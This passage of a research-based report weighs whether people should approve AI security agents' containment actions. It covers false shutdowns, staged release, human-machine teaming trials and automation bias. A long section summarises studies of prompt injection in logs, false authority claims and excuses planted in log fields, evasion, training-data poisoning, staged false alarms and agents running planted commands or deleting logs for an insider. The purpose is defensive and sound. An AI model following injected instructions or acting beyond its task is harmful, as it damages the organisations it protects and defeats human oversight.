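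A more damaging case began on 19 May 2026, when an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the production account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Google has not said publicly what prompted the suspension, according to InfoQ (2026). The case involved a cloud provider acting against a customer rather than a SOC defending its own network, but it shows the damage a wrong suspension can do, and suspending an account is also one of the most common containment actions.

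Railway filed an emergency ticket at 22:22 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29. By then every machine in the account had stopped and the disks were inaccessible, Khanduri and De Arkland write in Railway's own report. The platform was offline for about eight hours, according to webhosting.today (2026). Customers' software that Railway ran on Amazon's cloud and on Railway's own hardware kept running throughout, but nobody could reach it because the route to it depended on the suspended account.

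The Railway case supports the argument for keeping people in the loop better than the CrowdStrike outage does. Railway had an account manager at Google, who joined the response after the ticket was filed. If the suspension had needed that manager's approval, someone would at least have asked why a known customer's entire business was about to go offline.

### Reversing an action and undoing its harm

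Reversing an action can restore a system without undoing the harm the action caused. Google reversed the suspension within seven minutes of the ticket, but one Railway customer told InfoQ they had already made an emergency move to another cloud provider.

| Action | How someone reverses it | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | A missed exam or deadline |
| Suspend an account | Restore access | Services that stopped and need restarting |
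| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Failures while the file was missing |
| Shut down a payments server | Restart it | Lost sales and customers |
| Wipe a computer | Restore a backup, if there is one | Lost work, and lost evidence about the intruder |

A simple formula separates the two. Let F be the harm that remains however quickly someone reverses the action, r the loss for each hour the system is down, and T the number of hours until it works again. The cost of a false containment is then

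C = F + rT

Suppose a mistaken shutdown of the payments server lasts four hours and costs the company $100,000 an hour, plus another $100,000 of business that never comes back, for a total of $500,000. If waiting would cause $100,000 of extra damage, the act-or-wait threshold is 83%. Restoring the server in half an hour would cut the cost of the mistake to $150,000 and the threshold to 60%. Even with instant restoration, the threshold would be 50%, because the company would still lose the $100,000 of business (F).

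T includes the time before somebody notices the mistake, which may be hours overnight, even if reconnecting a laptop takes one click. The action can also break the means of reversing it. CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one, but computers that kept crashing could not reliably download it. A vendor should describe an action as reversible only after testing the reversal on a system in the state the action leaves behind.

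### Whether the person knows more than the machine

An obvious reply is to give the software the missing facts. Many organisations keep a change calendar, which lists planned work with its time, the systems involved and the people responsible. If the hospital's software could read the calendar, it might find the database move listed for two o'clock on Sunday, with the right account and destination, and let the move proceed. Somebody at the university could likewise record that students use a tunnelling service.

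This reply works for many routine cases and is cheaper than putting an analyst on every shift. But people make emergency repairs before they update the calendar. A vague entry such as "database maintenance, Sunday" also doesn't show that this particular copy is part of the planned work. An intruder who had taken over the administrator's account could steal the records while appearing to do the maintenance.

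The software could also send a message to the administrator's phone to check whether she started the copy. She would then supply the context without having to approve anything. The need for context therefore shows that the software needs information from people, but not that people must make the decision.

Human approval adds more when the facts don't determine the right response. If the administrator doesn't answer, the hospital has to choose between risking the theft of its patients' records and cutting the wards off from them. Managers should set a rule for this in advance, but the right choice may depend on what is happening in the wards that night.

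The argument also assumes that the person who decides knows the organisation. At two on a Sunday morning, that person may be a contractor who watches dozens of companies' networks and has never heard of the database move. In April 2025, a new feature of Microsoft's login service marked legitimate users as high-risk and locked them out. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Microsoft traced the problem to an internal error in logging tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in. A customer's administrators could have vouched for their own staff but could not have known about an error inside Microsoft.

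People's reactions can make a false alarm worse. After Defender removed the DigiCert certificates, some users concluded that their computers had malware and reinstalled the operating system, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026). Microsoft's correction could restore the certificates but not the time these users had spent reinstalling.

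A request for approval therefore has to reach someone who knows the affected system. For a hospital's records server, that is probably the head of the database team. If the analyst spends 40 minutes looking for that person's phone number, the attack can continue in the meantime. The hospital can avoid most of that delay by listing an owner and a deputy for each critical system in advance.

### Staged release compared with human approval

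Human approval would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. The validator had passed the file and the earlier patterns had worked, and CrowdStrike cites both as reasons for releasing it. An approver reviewing the same information, for one of a dozen updates that day, would almost certainly have approved it.

Staged release would have had a much better chance of limiting the damage. The supplier first sends an update to a small group of computers, then to larger groups only if no problems appear. The faulty pattern crashed Windows the next time the sensor used it to examine a named pipe, so the first crashes would have come quickly. If the first group had held 1% of the machines that eventually failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's own analysis concludes that each new pattern should be released in stages, and the company has since adopted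 the practice.

Staged updates predate 2024. According to the hearing record, the security company Symantec began releasing updates incrementally after one of its faulty updates crashed computers in 2007, and it built a way to return a computer automatically to a working state. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to SecurityWeek. The last customers to receive an update wait longer for protection against new attacks, but the first stage need not last long to catch a fault that appears immediately.

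Defensive agents could work in a similar way. An agent that flags 2,000 laptops as infected with malware could isolate 20, check whether they really have it, and only then continue. If the malware is real and spreading, the other 1,980 stay exposed during the check, so the first stage has to be short. Staging also requires many similar targets. A hospital with a single records server cannot isolate part of it as a test, so someone who knows what the wards are using it for should decide whether to isolate it.

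## The argument from deception and manipulation of the defending machine

Nobody intended the CrowdStrike outage or the Railway suspension, but an attacker who understands a defensive agent may be able to cause a similar failure on purpose. This is a second argument for keeping people in the loop. The agent has to read material that attackers write, such as emails, logs and files. It can also disconnect computers and suspend accounts, so anyone who misleads it can make it do these things. Because a vendor may sell the same agent to thousands of organisations, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. A person should approve the agent's important actions, because a person is unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

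*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published in May 2026, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical patching agent. The organisation gives the agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs, which the insider could not have deleted directly and which may have been the only record of the insider's actions.

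Agents can also go too far when nobody is deceiving them, as they did in incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

### Four ways to make the defence fail

**Hidden instructions.** A language model receives its operator's instructions and the data it must analyse as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the data for the model to follow. Logs are an easy place to put them because they record what outsiders send, including the usernames typed at a login page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

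They tested 48 combinations of attack, defence and task on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old, using 120 malicious log entries for each combination. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry harmless. False claims to speak for the security team did so for 68% of entries when there were no defences. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%, but combining the warning with a restriction on the model's answers raised it to 33%.

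Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, ran a newer and larger test of three production models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and still succeeded 8.4% of the time against several layers of defence.

An attacker who deceives an agent that can run commands may cause more harm than a mislabelled alert. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models set up to find and fix faults, a job similar to a defensive agent's. In 160 trials per model, one model ran the planted command word for word 86.2% of the time. Another never did, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19% of its trials.

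**Inputs built to escape detection.** Attackers can also shape malicious software so that a detector classifies it as harmless, which is known as evasion. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a machine-learning detector for Windows programs. Adding random or harmless filler to malicious files got at most 1% of them past the detector, while filler calculated with full access to the detector's internals got 16.8% past it.

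A plausible excuse may be enough to deceive a language model that reviews security alerts. Canale simulated a company of 200 people, with systems modelled on Google's published infrastructure. An automated attacker wrote excuses into the log fields it controlled, for example a ticket number that seemed to justify an unusual request. The attacker saw only the model's verdict and could then try again. In some runs, a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close.

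| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed as harmless without a cover story | 19 | 4 |
| Of the rest, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed after all attempts (eight and four) | 56% | 17% |
| The same, with the fixed policy | 30% | 8% |

The stronger model did much better, but the numbers are small, since 17% of the remaining 24 attacks is only four. A filter that searches for instructions would miss these stories because they contain none. Deleting every suspicious phrase isn't safe either. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) observes that the same string may be an attack on an agent summarising an incident and essential evidence for one collecting traces of the intruder.

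Some detection software learns what is normal from a network's recent activity. An intruder already inside the network during that period could teach it to treat the intrusion as normal. Attackers can also poison the data an agent keeps learning from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who falsely reports that secure software components fail and a malicious one works, until a coding agent recommends the malicious one.

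There is less measured evidence for poisoning of security agents than for prompt injection, but one of Canale's experiments shows how much a training signal can matter even without an attacker. Canale rewarded a small triage model with 1 point for closing a false alert and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was real and nothing if it was false. If p is the chance that the alert is real, the average rewards are

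closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore gives the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Six separate training runs raised that share to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it.

**Staged false containment.** The attacker can also make a healthy machine look infected so that the defence shuts it down. *SecODD* (2026) describes an accidental case, in which an approved migration renames so many files that the defending agent mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. An attacker who cannot break into a payments server might be able to imitate such signs so that the agent causes the outage. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis,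 Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the three attacker goals that its design must withstand.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, demonstrated a similar attack on agents that manage IT systems. They sent requests designed to produce errors, and the resulting logs led the agents to damage those systems. The attack was fully automatic and needed no prior knowledge of the target. Removing user-written content from the logs reliably blocked the attack in their experiments.

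It is unclear how often staging would work against a SOC's containment agent. Karanjai and colleagues included false alarms among their four attack goals, but their headline success rate combines all four. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic containment actions each day hit legitimate activity that resembled an attack without anyone having staged it.

Staging also undermines the earlier calculation of when to act at once. In that example, three checks left 8 real alerts a day and 0.1 false ones, so about 99% were real. If an attacker adds eight imitations good enough to pass all three checks, the share falls to

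8 / (8 + 0.1 + 8) ≈ 50%

This is still far above the 4% threshold for isolating a staff laptop at once, but well below the 83% threshold for the payments server, so the attacker will choose the server.

### Why similar machines fail together

Adding a second machine to check the first helps only if it does not fall for the same trick. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(check fails, given that the agent failed)

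The second term may be much higher than the check's ordinary error rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a public competition where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. But 44 to 81% of the attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked when the researchers tried them on the others.

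Suppose the agent is the most robust model, which fails against 0.5% of attacks, and the model checking it normally fails against 5%. If their failures were unrelated, 0.5% × 5% = 0.025% of attacks would get past both. If an attack that beats the agent has a 44% chance of also beating the checker, the figure is 0.22%, nearly nine times higher. The checker is still worth having because it stops more than half of the attacks that beat the agent, but it helps less than you would expect from its 5% failure rate.

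Identical copies of a model should share even more weaknesses than different models do. An attacker can buy the product, practise on it in private and then use whatever worked to attack other customers. Copies do not always give the same answer, and many attacks in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, but this variation gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

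These rates come from general-purpose agents, and the attackers could see more of each agent's task than they usually would. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. However, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between capability and robustness. *INFUSE* (2026), a more recent benchmark with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, concludes that capability alone does not make a model robust.

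### What a human approver sees

People fall for tricks too, which is why phishing works. The argument requires only that people and the machine fall for different tricks, but even that can be false if the person depends on the machine for her information.

In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. Text imitating the format of the log system corrupted 96% of them when there were no defences and 38% under the strictest output limits. The summaries left out an attack or played it down more often than they called it harmless outright, which was rare, and an analyst reading one would see nothing odd. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that false evidence is especially persuasive when it comes from a system whose other reports are sound.

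The design of *SENTINEL-RL* has this potential weakness, because one language model writes the explanation that the analyst reads and another checks the evidence. If a planted log entry misleads both models and the analyst reads only the explanation, all three have relied on the same false entry.

Requiring approval also doesn't stop attacks that the machine dismisses, because nobody receives a request. Even when nobody tried to deceive them, the language models in Canale's simulation removed about 90% of false alerts but left 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks with no alert. In the same simulation, automatic containment based on the model's verdicts stopped 17 attacks. Having a person handle every alert stopped 32, but took 76 reviews a day instead of 6 and a median of 29 minutes instead of 9.

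It is better to decide in advance which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended design, a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached a person whatever the model concluded, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement. The fixed rule cannot help with attacks that no detector notices, and the system found only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for.

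### Other ways to limit deception

Human approval has at least three competitors, and some of them work better against particular attacks.

The first is to give the agent fewer powers. If the patching agent cannot write to the firewall logs, no wording will make it delete them, and nobody has to notice the odd request. Telling an agent not to do something is weaker. When Shah instructed the models to investigate but not carry out fixes, most of them almost never ran a planted command, but one still did so 30% of the time, which it could not have done without a tool for running commands.

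Koutidis and colleagues apply this idea to containment. Their model can only choose an action and its target, and the action must come from a short list that includes blocking an address and disabling a user. Separate software checks the target's format and writes the command. An attacker therefore can't make the model invent a destructive command, but may still get it to disable the wrong user. To prevent staged containment, the organisation also has to put its critical systems beyond the agent's reach.

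They also tested a filter for hidden instructions, which raised the number of attacks detected from 50 to 189 out of 200, leaving 11 that still got through. It wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines and increased the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds on their hardware. A filter like this is useful alongside narrow privileges but is a poor substitute for them.

Another option is to require evidence from separate sources. *SecODD* recommends two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Two logs from the same server may not be independent, because an intruder who controls the server may be able to forge both. A record from network equipment the intruder has not reached is better. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who can delete or delay records as well as forge them. Such an attacker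 could hide the second sign.

A second system can also check the first, provided it does not simply accept the first one's conclusions. SC Media reports an attack in which researchers planted a false error report in a monitoring service. The service's AI repeated the researchers' suggested fix as its own finding, and a coding agent that had not examined the original report then ran the malicious software recommended in the fix. A program with fixed rules, like the one that checked response plans in *SOCpilot*, is a more independent check than another language model because persuasive text cannot change its rules, but it will miss whatever those rules do not cover.

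### When a person is an independent check

Suppose the hospital's agent asks to isolate the records server because ransomware appears to be encrypting it. An analyst who approves the request after reading only the agent's summary adds little protection. If someone has misled the agent by planting false log entries, its summary will probably mislead her too, even if she rarely makes mistakes when she can see the evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse.

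If she instead phones the head of the database team, using a number from the staff directory rather than one in the ticket, she may learn that the team is moving the records that night. An attacker who can write to the logs cannot change that answer. She could also look at the server herself or check a backup system that the intruder has not reached.

She is therefore an independent check when she has a source of information that the attacker does not control and enough time and authority to act on it. The organisation must also decide beforehand which cases reach her, as the six agencies recommend, because a deceived agent might otherwise decide that it needs no approval.

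Checks like this take minutes, and an attacker who can stage alerts can stage enough of them to wear the analyst out. An organisation can probably require these checks only for a few actions, such as shutting down the records server. For ordinary laptops, narrow privileges and a quick way to reconnect a machine take less effort, and they still work when both the agent and the analyst have been fooled.

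## Whether people and machines defend better together

In hundreds of experiments, most of them outside security, people and machines working together did better on average than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together should still help when the person can add information the agent lacks. For example, an analyst who phones the head of the database team may learn something that leads to a better decision than the agent would make alone.

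Those are two different standards of success. Let H be the person's score alone, A the machine's score alone and T their score together.

The machine helps the person if T > H

The team beats both of its members if T > max(H, A)

The first standard is enough for a SOC that must keep its analysts in charge, perhaps for legal reasons. A SOC deciding whether an agent should wait for approval needs the second standard, because it has the option of letting the agent act alone.

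### Experiments outside security

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the second gap puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

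The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outscored the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outscored people. In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the combination 69%. The AI also scored 73% at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

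Combinations of people and AI performed worse by 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, and better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content, though that gain could be due to chance. Triage and approval are both decision tasks. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person also made the final choice after seeing the AI's input, much as an analyst does when approving containment.

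These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used AI for classification or prediction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.35, so newer AI has not closed the gap. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

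The newer analysis also found better results on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison is exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it suggests giving analysts work that the machine does badly instead of having them repeat its decisions.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure for security. Suppose an agent alone makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Nine isolate a laptop, at a cost of $200 each, and one shuts down a payments server, at a cost of $500,000. With a human reviewer there are 20 mistakes, but all of them isolate laptops. A meta-analysis of average scores could rate the team worse than the agent alone because it makes twice as many mistakes, even though they cost $4,000 instead of $501,800.

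### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer corrects some of the machine's mistakes and spoils some of its correct decisions. If the machine is right with probability a, and she overrules a share r of its wrong decisions and a share u of its right ones, then for a yes-or-no decision their accuracy together is

T = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than the machine's own accuracy only when

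r/u > a/(1 − a)

To improve the accuracy of a machine that is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. The ratio rises to 19 if the machine is right 95% of the time, and to 99 if it is right 99% of the time. When the vendor releases a better model, the same reviewer can therefore go from improving the machine's accuracy to reducing it, without getting any worse at her job. She is unlikely to reach a ratio of 99 by looking at the same evidence as the machine, but she might if she can phone the owner of the server.

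### Trials with security staff

The most informative trial in a SOC task comes from Microsoft, which tested its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to work unaided, to see the agent's verdicts and reasons, or to receive the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono falsified some of its verdicts to see how analysts would react.

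The trial scored analysts with F1, which combines precision (the share of emails called malicious that really are) and recall (the share of malicious emails caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores for analysts working with the agent assume that the analysts read only the emails it flagged and that it closed the rest. The agent's own scores follow from its precision and recall.

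| | Analysts alone | Agent alone | Analysts with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no mistakes | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Agent has 80% precision and recall | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The agent helped the analysts a great deal, but the team did not beat the agent alone in either case. Analysts overruled the agent on 12% of the malicious emails it flagged, and they caught only 46% of its false alarms. By the formula, those rates mean that their review of flagged emails raises accuracy only if fewer than about 79% of the agent's flags are correct.

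Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. The numbers support this less strongly than the paper suggests. In a batch of 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall would flag 96 of the malicious emails and close the other 24. Analysts who also read the closed emails would catch about 13 of those 24, but they would have to read 880 more emails and would raise about 120 false alarms. Bono calls the benefit minimal, but catching 13 more phishing emails could matter a lot if one of them targets an administrator's password.

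Other trials address only the first standard. Ndichu and colleagues describe an earlier Microsoft trial in which novices with an AI assistant worked 26% faster and 7% more accurately, a result that nobody has independently replicated. The training company Hack The Box found that people with AI agents solved three dozen security challenges much faster than human-only teams, according to MSSP Alert's *Security Teams with AI Agents and Humans are Most Effective*. The headline goes further than this result, because a comparison with human-only teams can't show that the mixed teams beat AI alone.

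*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, October 2026) put people and machines in the same defensive role. In its game, a defender picks one of six cloud systems to protect while an attacking program picks one to hit. The program mostly guesses at first and learns over 40 rounds. Eighty crowdworkers with software or IT jobs played the defender, and half of them saw a model's forecasts of how the attack would move. Players with forecasts kept 85.9% of the data safe on average, against 85.3% for those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

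Two automated defenders played the same game. They led the people in rounds 11 to 20 and trailed them in the rest, always by small margins. The scoring leaves little room for a difference because at most one system can fall in each round. If all six systems held the same amount of data, even the worst possible defender would score 83%. Aref and colleagues treat the comparison between people and machines as descriptive, and a ranking from one six-system game would be a poor guide to performance in a real security operations centre.

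Hacking contests give a better reason to expect gains from teamwork. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave AI agents the same fresh challenges as human teams in a live contest. The best agent would have placed second among the top ten human teams, for $96 in model fees. Some challenges that people found hard were easy for the agents, and vice versa. This matters because a team can beat both of its members only if they make different mistakes. These were contest puzzles, though, with no real systems at stake.

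### Fieldwork and military exercises

Studies of working SOCs give clearer evidence of how analysts use AI than of whether it improves their decisions. Ndichu and colleagues summarise one in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at and made the important decisions themselves. This kind of division of labour did well in the meta-analysis, but the SOC study did not measure whether investigations became more accurate.

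Military exercises should offer a stronger test, because organisers can give an agent to some teams and not others. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 trial in which six teams each protected a simulated power grid. Three teams, picked at random, received a prototype agent, and the researchers measured how long systems stayed up. Six teams are too few for a firm answer. Even if all three assisted teams had beaten all three others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three teams out of six.

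Another exercise compared an AI's defence plans with those of 17 expert teams given the same scenario. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* found that AI could greatly speed up planning but concluded that commanders still needed people working with the AI.

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory funded until March 2025, studied teamwork more directly. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led this part of the work, and its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes a console for managing simulated defensive agents at different levels of autonomy. Users could set an agent's policy, watch it work, correct it while it was running and review its actions afterwards. The consultancy's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that military users evaluated the prototypes,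 but it gives no scores. The trials therefore support the idea that military staff can try out such controls, but provide no measure of whether they defend better with them.

Two results from elsewhere in the programme concern machines defending alone. In one project, a trained agent outperformed a rule-based defender that a human analyst had helped to develop. In another, BAE Systems found that the winner of an earlier contest for defensive agents was highly exploitable once the attacker varied its strategy. A machine can therefore score higher against a familiar attacker than it would against a new one, which makes a human partner look less useful than she would be against the new attacker.

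### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two large contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help.

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016, seven computers competed to find flaws in specially written programs, patch their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. Later that week it competed against 14 human teams in the DEF CON conference's hacking tournament and came last. The human teams had software tools of their own, so the result showed that in 2016 people using such tools were clearly better than the best autonomous machine.

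For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers inserted flaws into real open-source software. Seven finalists' systems, which combined language models with older analysis tools, searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA reported that together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average task cost about $152.

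Neither contest included a mixed team with the same machine, so neither can show whether such a team would outperform both the people alone and the machine alone. They do show how quickly the better performer can change. A rule that made sense when Mayhem came last, such as having a person redo every step, may lower the quality of the work ten years later.

Since the contests, public-sector cyber teams in a UK pilot have used frontier models to find critical weaknesses in government code repositories, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

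AI that writes patches could easily make human review the slow step in patching. A system that finishes a patch every 45 minutes produces 32 a day. An engineer who needs an hour to review each one gets through eight in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by 24 a day. An organisation can run more copies of the system overnight but can't hire reviewers that fast. It is less clear whether review is already the main delay, because public figures rarely separate review time from the time spent testing a patch and waiting until the business will tolerate a restart. Testing and waiting both took time before AI wrote any patches.

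### How human review fails

A security operations centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day and spends six minutes on each needs 100 analyst-hours a day. Five analysts working eight-hour shifts have only 40. They can investigate 400 alerts a day and leave 600, which creates a backlog of 3,000 by the end of a five-day week, or they can spend 2.4 minutes on every alert, which is barely enough to identify the owner of the affected laptop.

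**Alert fatigue** is the decline in attention and judgement caused by a constant stream of mostly false alerts. Two of the measures Ndichu and colleagues propose for it are the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision (60% in their example) and how far an analyst's accuracy has fallen since the start of a shift. Few SOCs could calculate the second, because they rarely learn which of the alerts they closed were real.

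Software that closes 90% of the alerts would cut the work to ten hours. The five analysts could then spend 24 minutes on each remaining alert. But nobody would see an attack among the 900 alerts the software closed, and the analysts would have to decide how far to trust the software on the other 100.

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that **automation bias** can lead to: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In Bono's trial, for example, analysts working alone missed 17% of one set of malicious emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46%. They were much more careful when the agent called an email malicious, and did not simply approve that verdict.

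Some of this reliance was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and they earned more for working quickly. Someone in that position may sensibly spend less time on an email the agent has cleared, but the SOC still misses the attack if the agent was wrong and the analyst doesn't notice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A SOC should therefore make rejecting a containment request as easy as approving it. If rejection requires a written justification and approval takes one click, analysts will approve some requests they would otherwise have rejected.

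Training and a stake in the outcome seem to help people resist wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the predicted chance of following it was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the studies that found it used crowdworkers with no stake in the answer. But expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, since Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar job.

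Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* finds that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable, because they can make people trust the machine too much and help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, people can easily check the claim that an account logged in from two countries within ten minutes, but not a fluent paragraph about suspicious behaviour.

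**Lapses of attention** are likely when real attacks are rare. An analyst who spends six minutes on each alert handles 80 in a day. If one alert in 10,000 is real, as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, she will see a real attack about once every 125 working days. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a stand-in for watching radar, and found that they missed more of them after the first half-hour. An analyst's work is more varied than that laboratory task, but she is still unlikely to be at her best when a real attack arrives.

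A good filter helps here by raising the share of alerts that are real, but watching an agent that is nearly always right makes the problem worse. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which analysts began by manually verifying everything an AI assistant suggested. As the assistant proved accurate, they came to step in only when they thought it necessary. The paper treats this as growing trust, but people also stop noticing errors this way. The only way to tell the two apart is to plant errors and count how many the analysts catch.

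**Loss of skill** takes longer to appear. Junior analysts learn what an ordinary network looks like by closing thousands of dull alerts. If an agent closes those alerts, in five years the SOC may have nobody who can check the agent's work. There is little direct evidence of this in security, but a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found a similar decline in medicine. After doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in unaided procedures fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall. A SOC could guard against the same decline by having analysts work some alerts unaided each week, which would also show how good they still are.

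### How much to review

If reviewers make mistakes, reviewing more alerts can let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) models this trade-off. It supports the model with a simulation that uses invented detectors, and includes no data from a working security operations centre.

In the model, three layers of detection together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share s of the alerts, chosen at random, and the software acts on the rest without asking. An analyst approves action on 90% of the real attacks she reviews and 5% of the false alarms. The share of attacks that lead to action, D, and the share of harmless events that do, F, are then

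D = 0.984 × [0.90s + (1 − s)]

F = 0.143 × [0.05s + (1 − s)]

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review nearly eliminates false containment but lets through more than one attack in ten. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all.

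That is probably true of real SOCs, but these equations don't show it. Both are linear, so every extra review gives up the same amount of detection for the same reduction in false alarms. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, which makes about 12% of alerts real. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $200, an average review saves about $167 in false containment but has a 1.2% chance of dismissing a real attack. The two balance when a missed attack costs about $13,500, so the SOC should review every alert if a missed attack costs less than that and none if it costs more.

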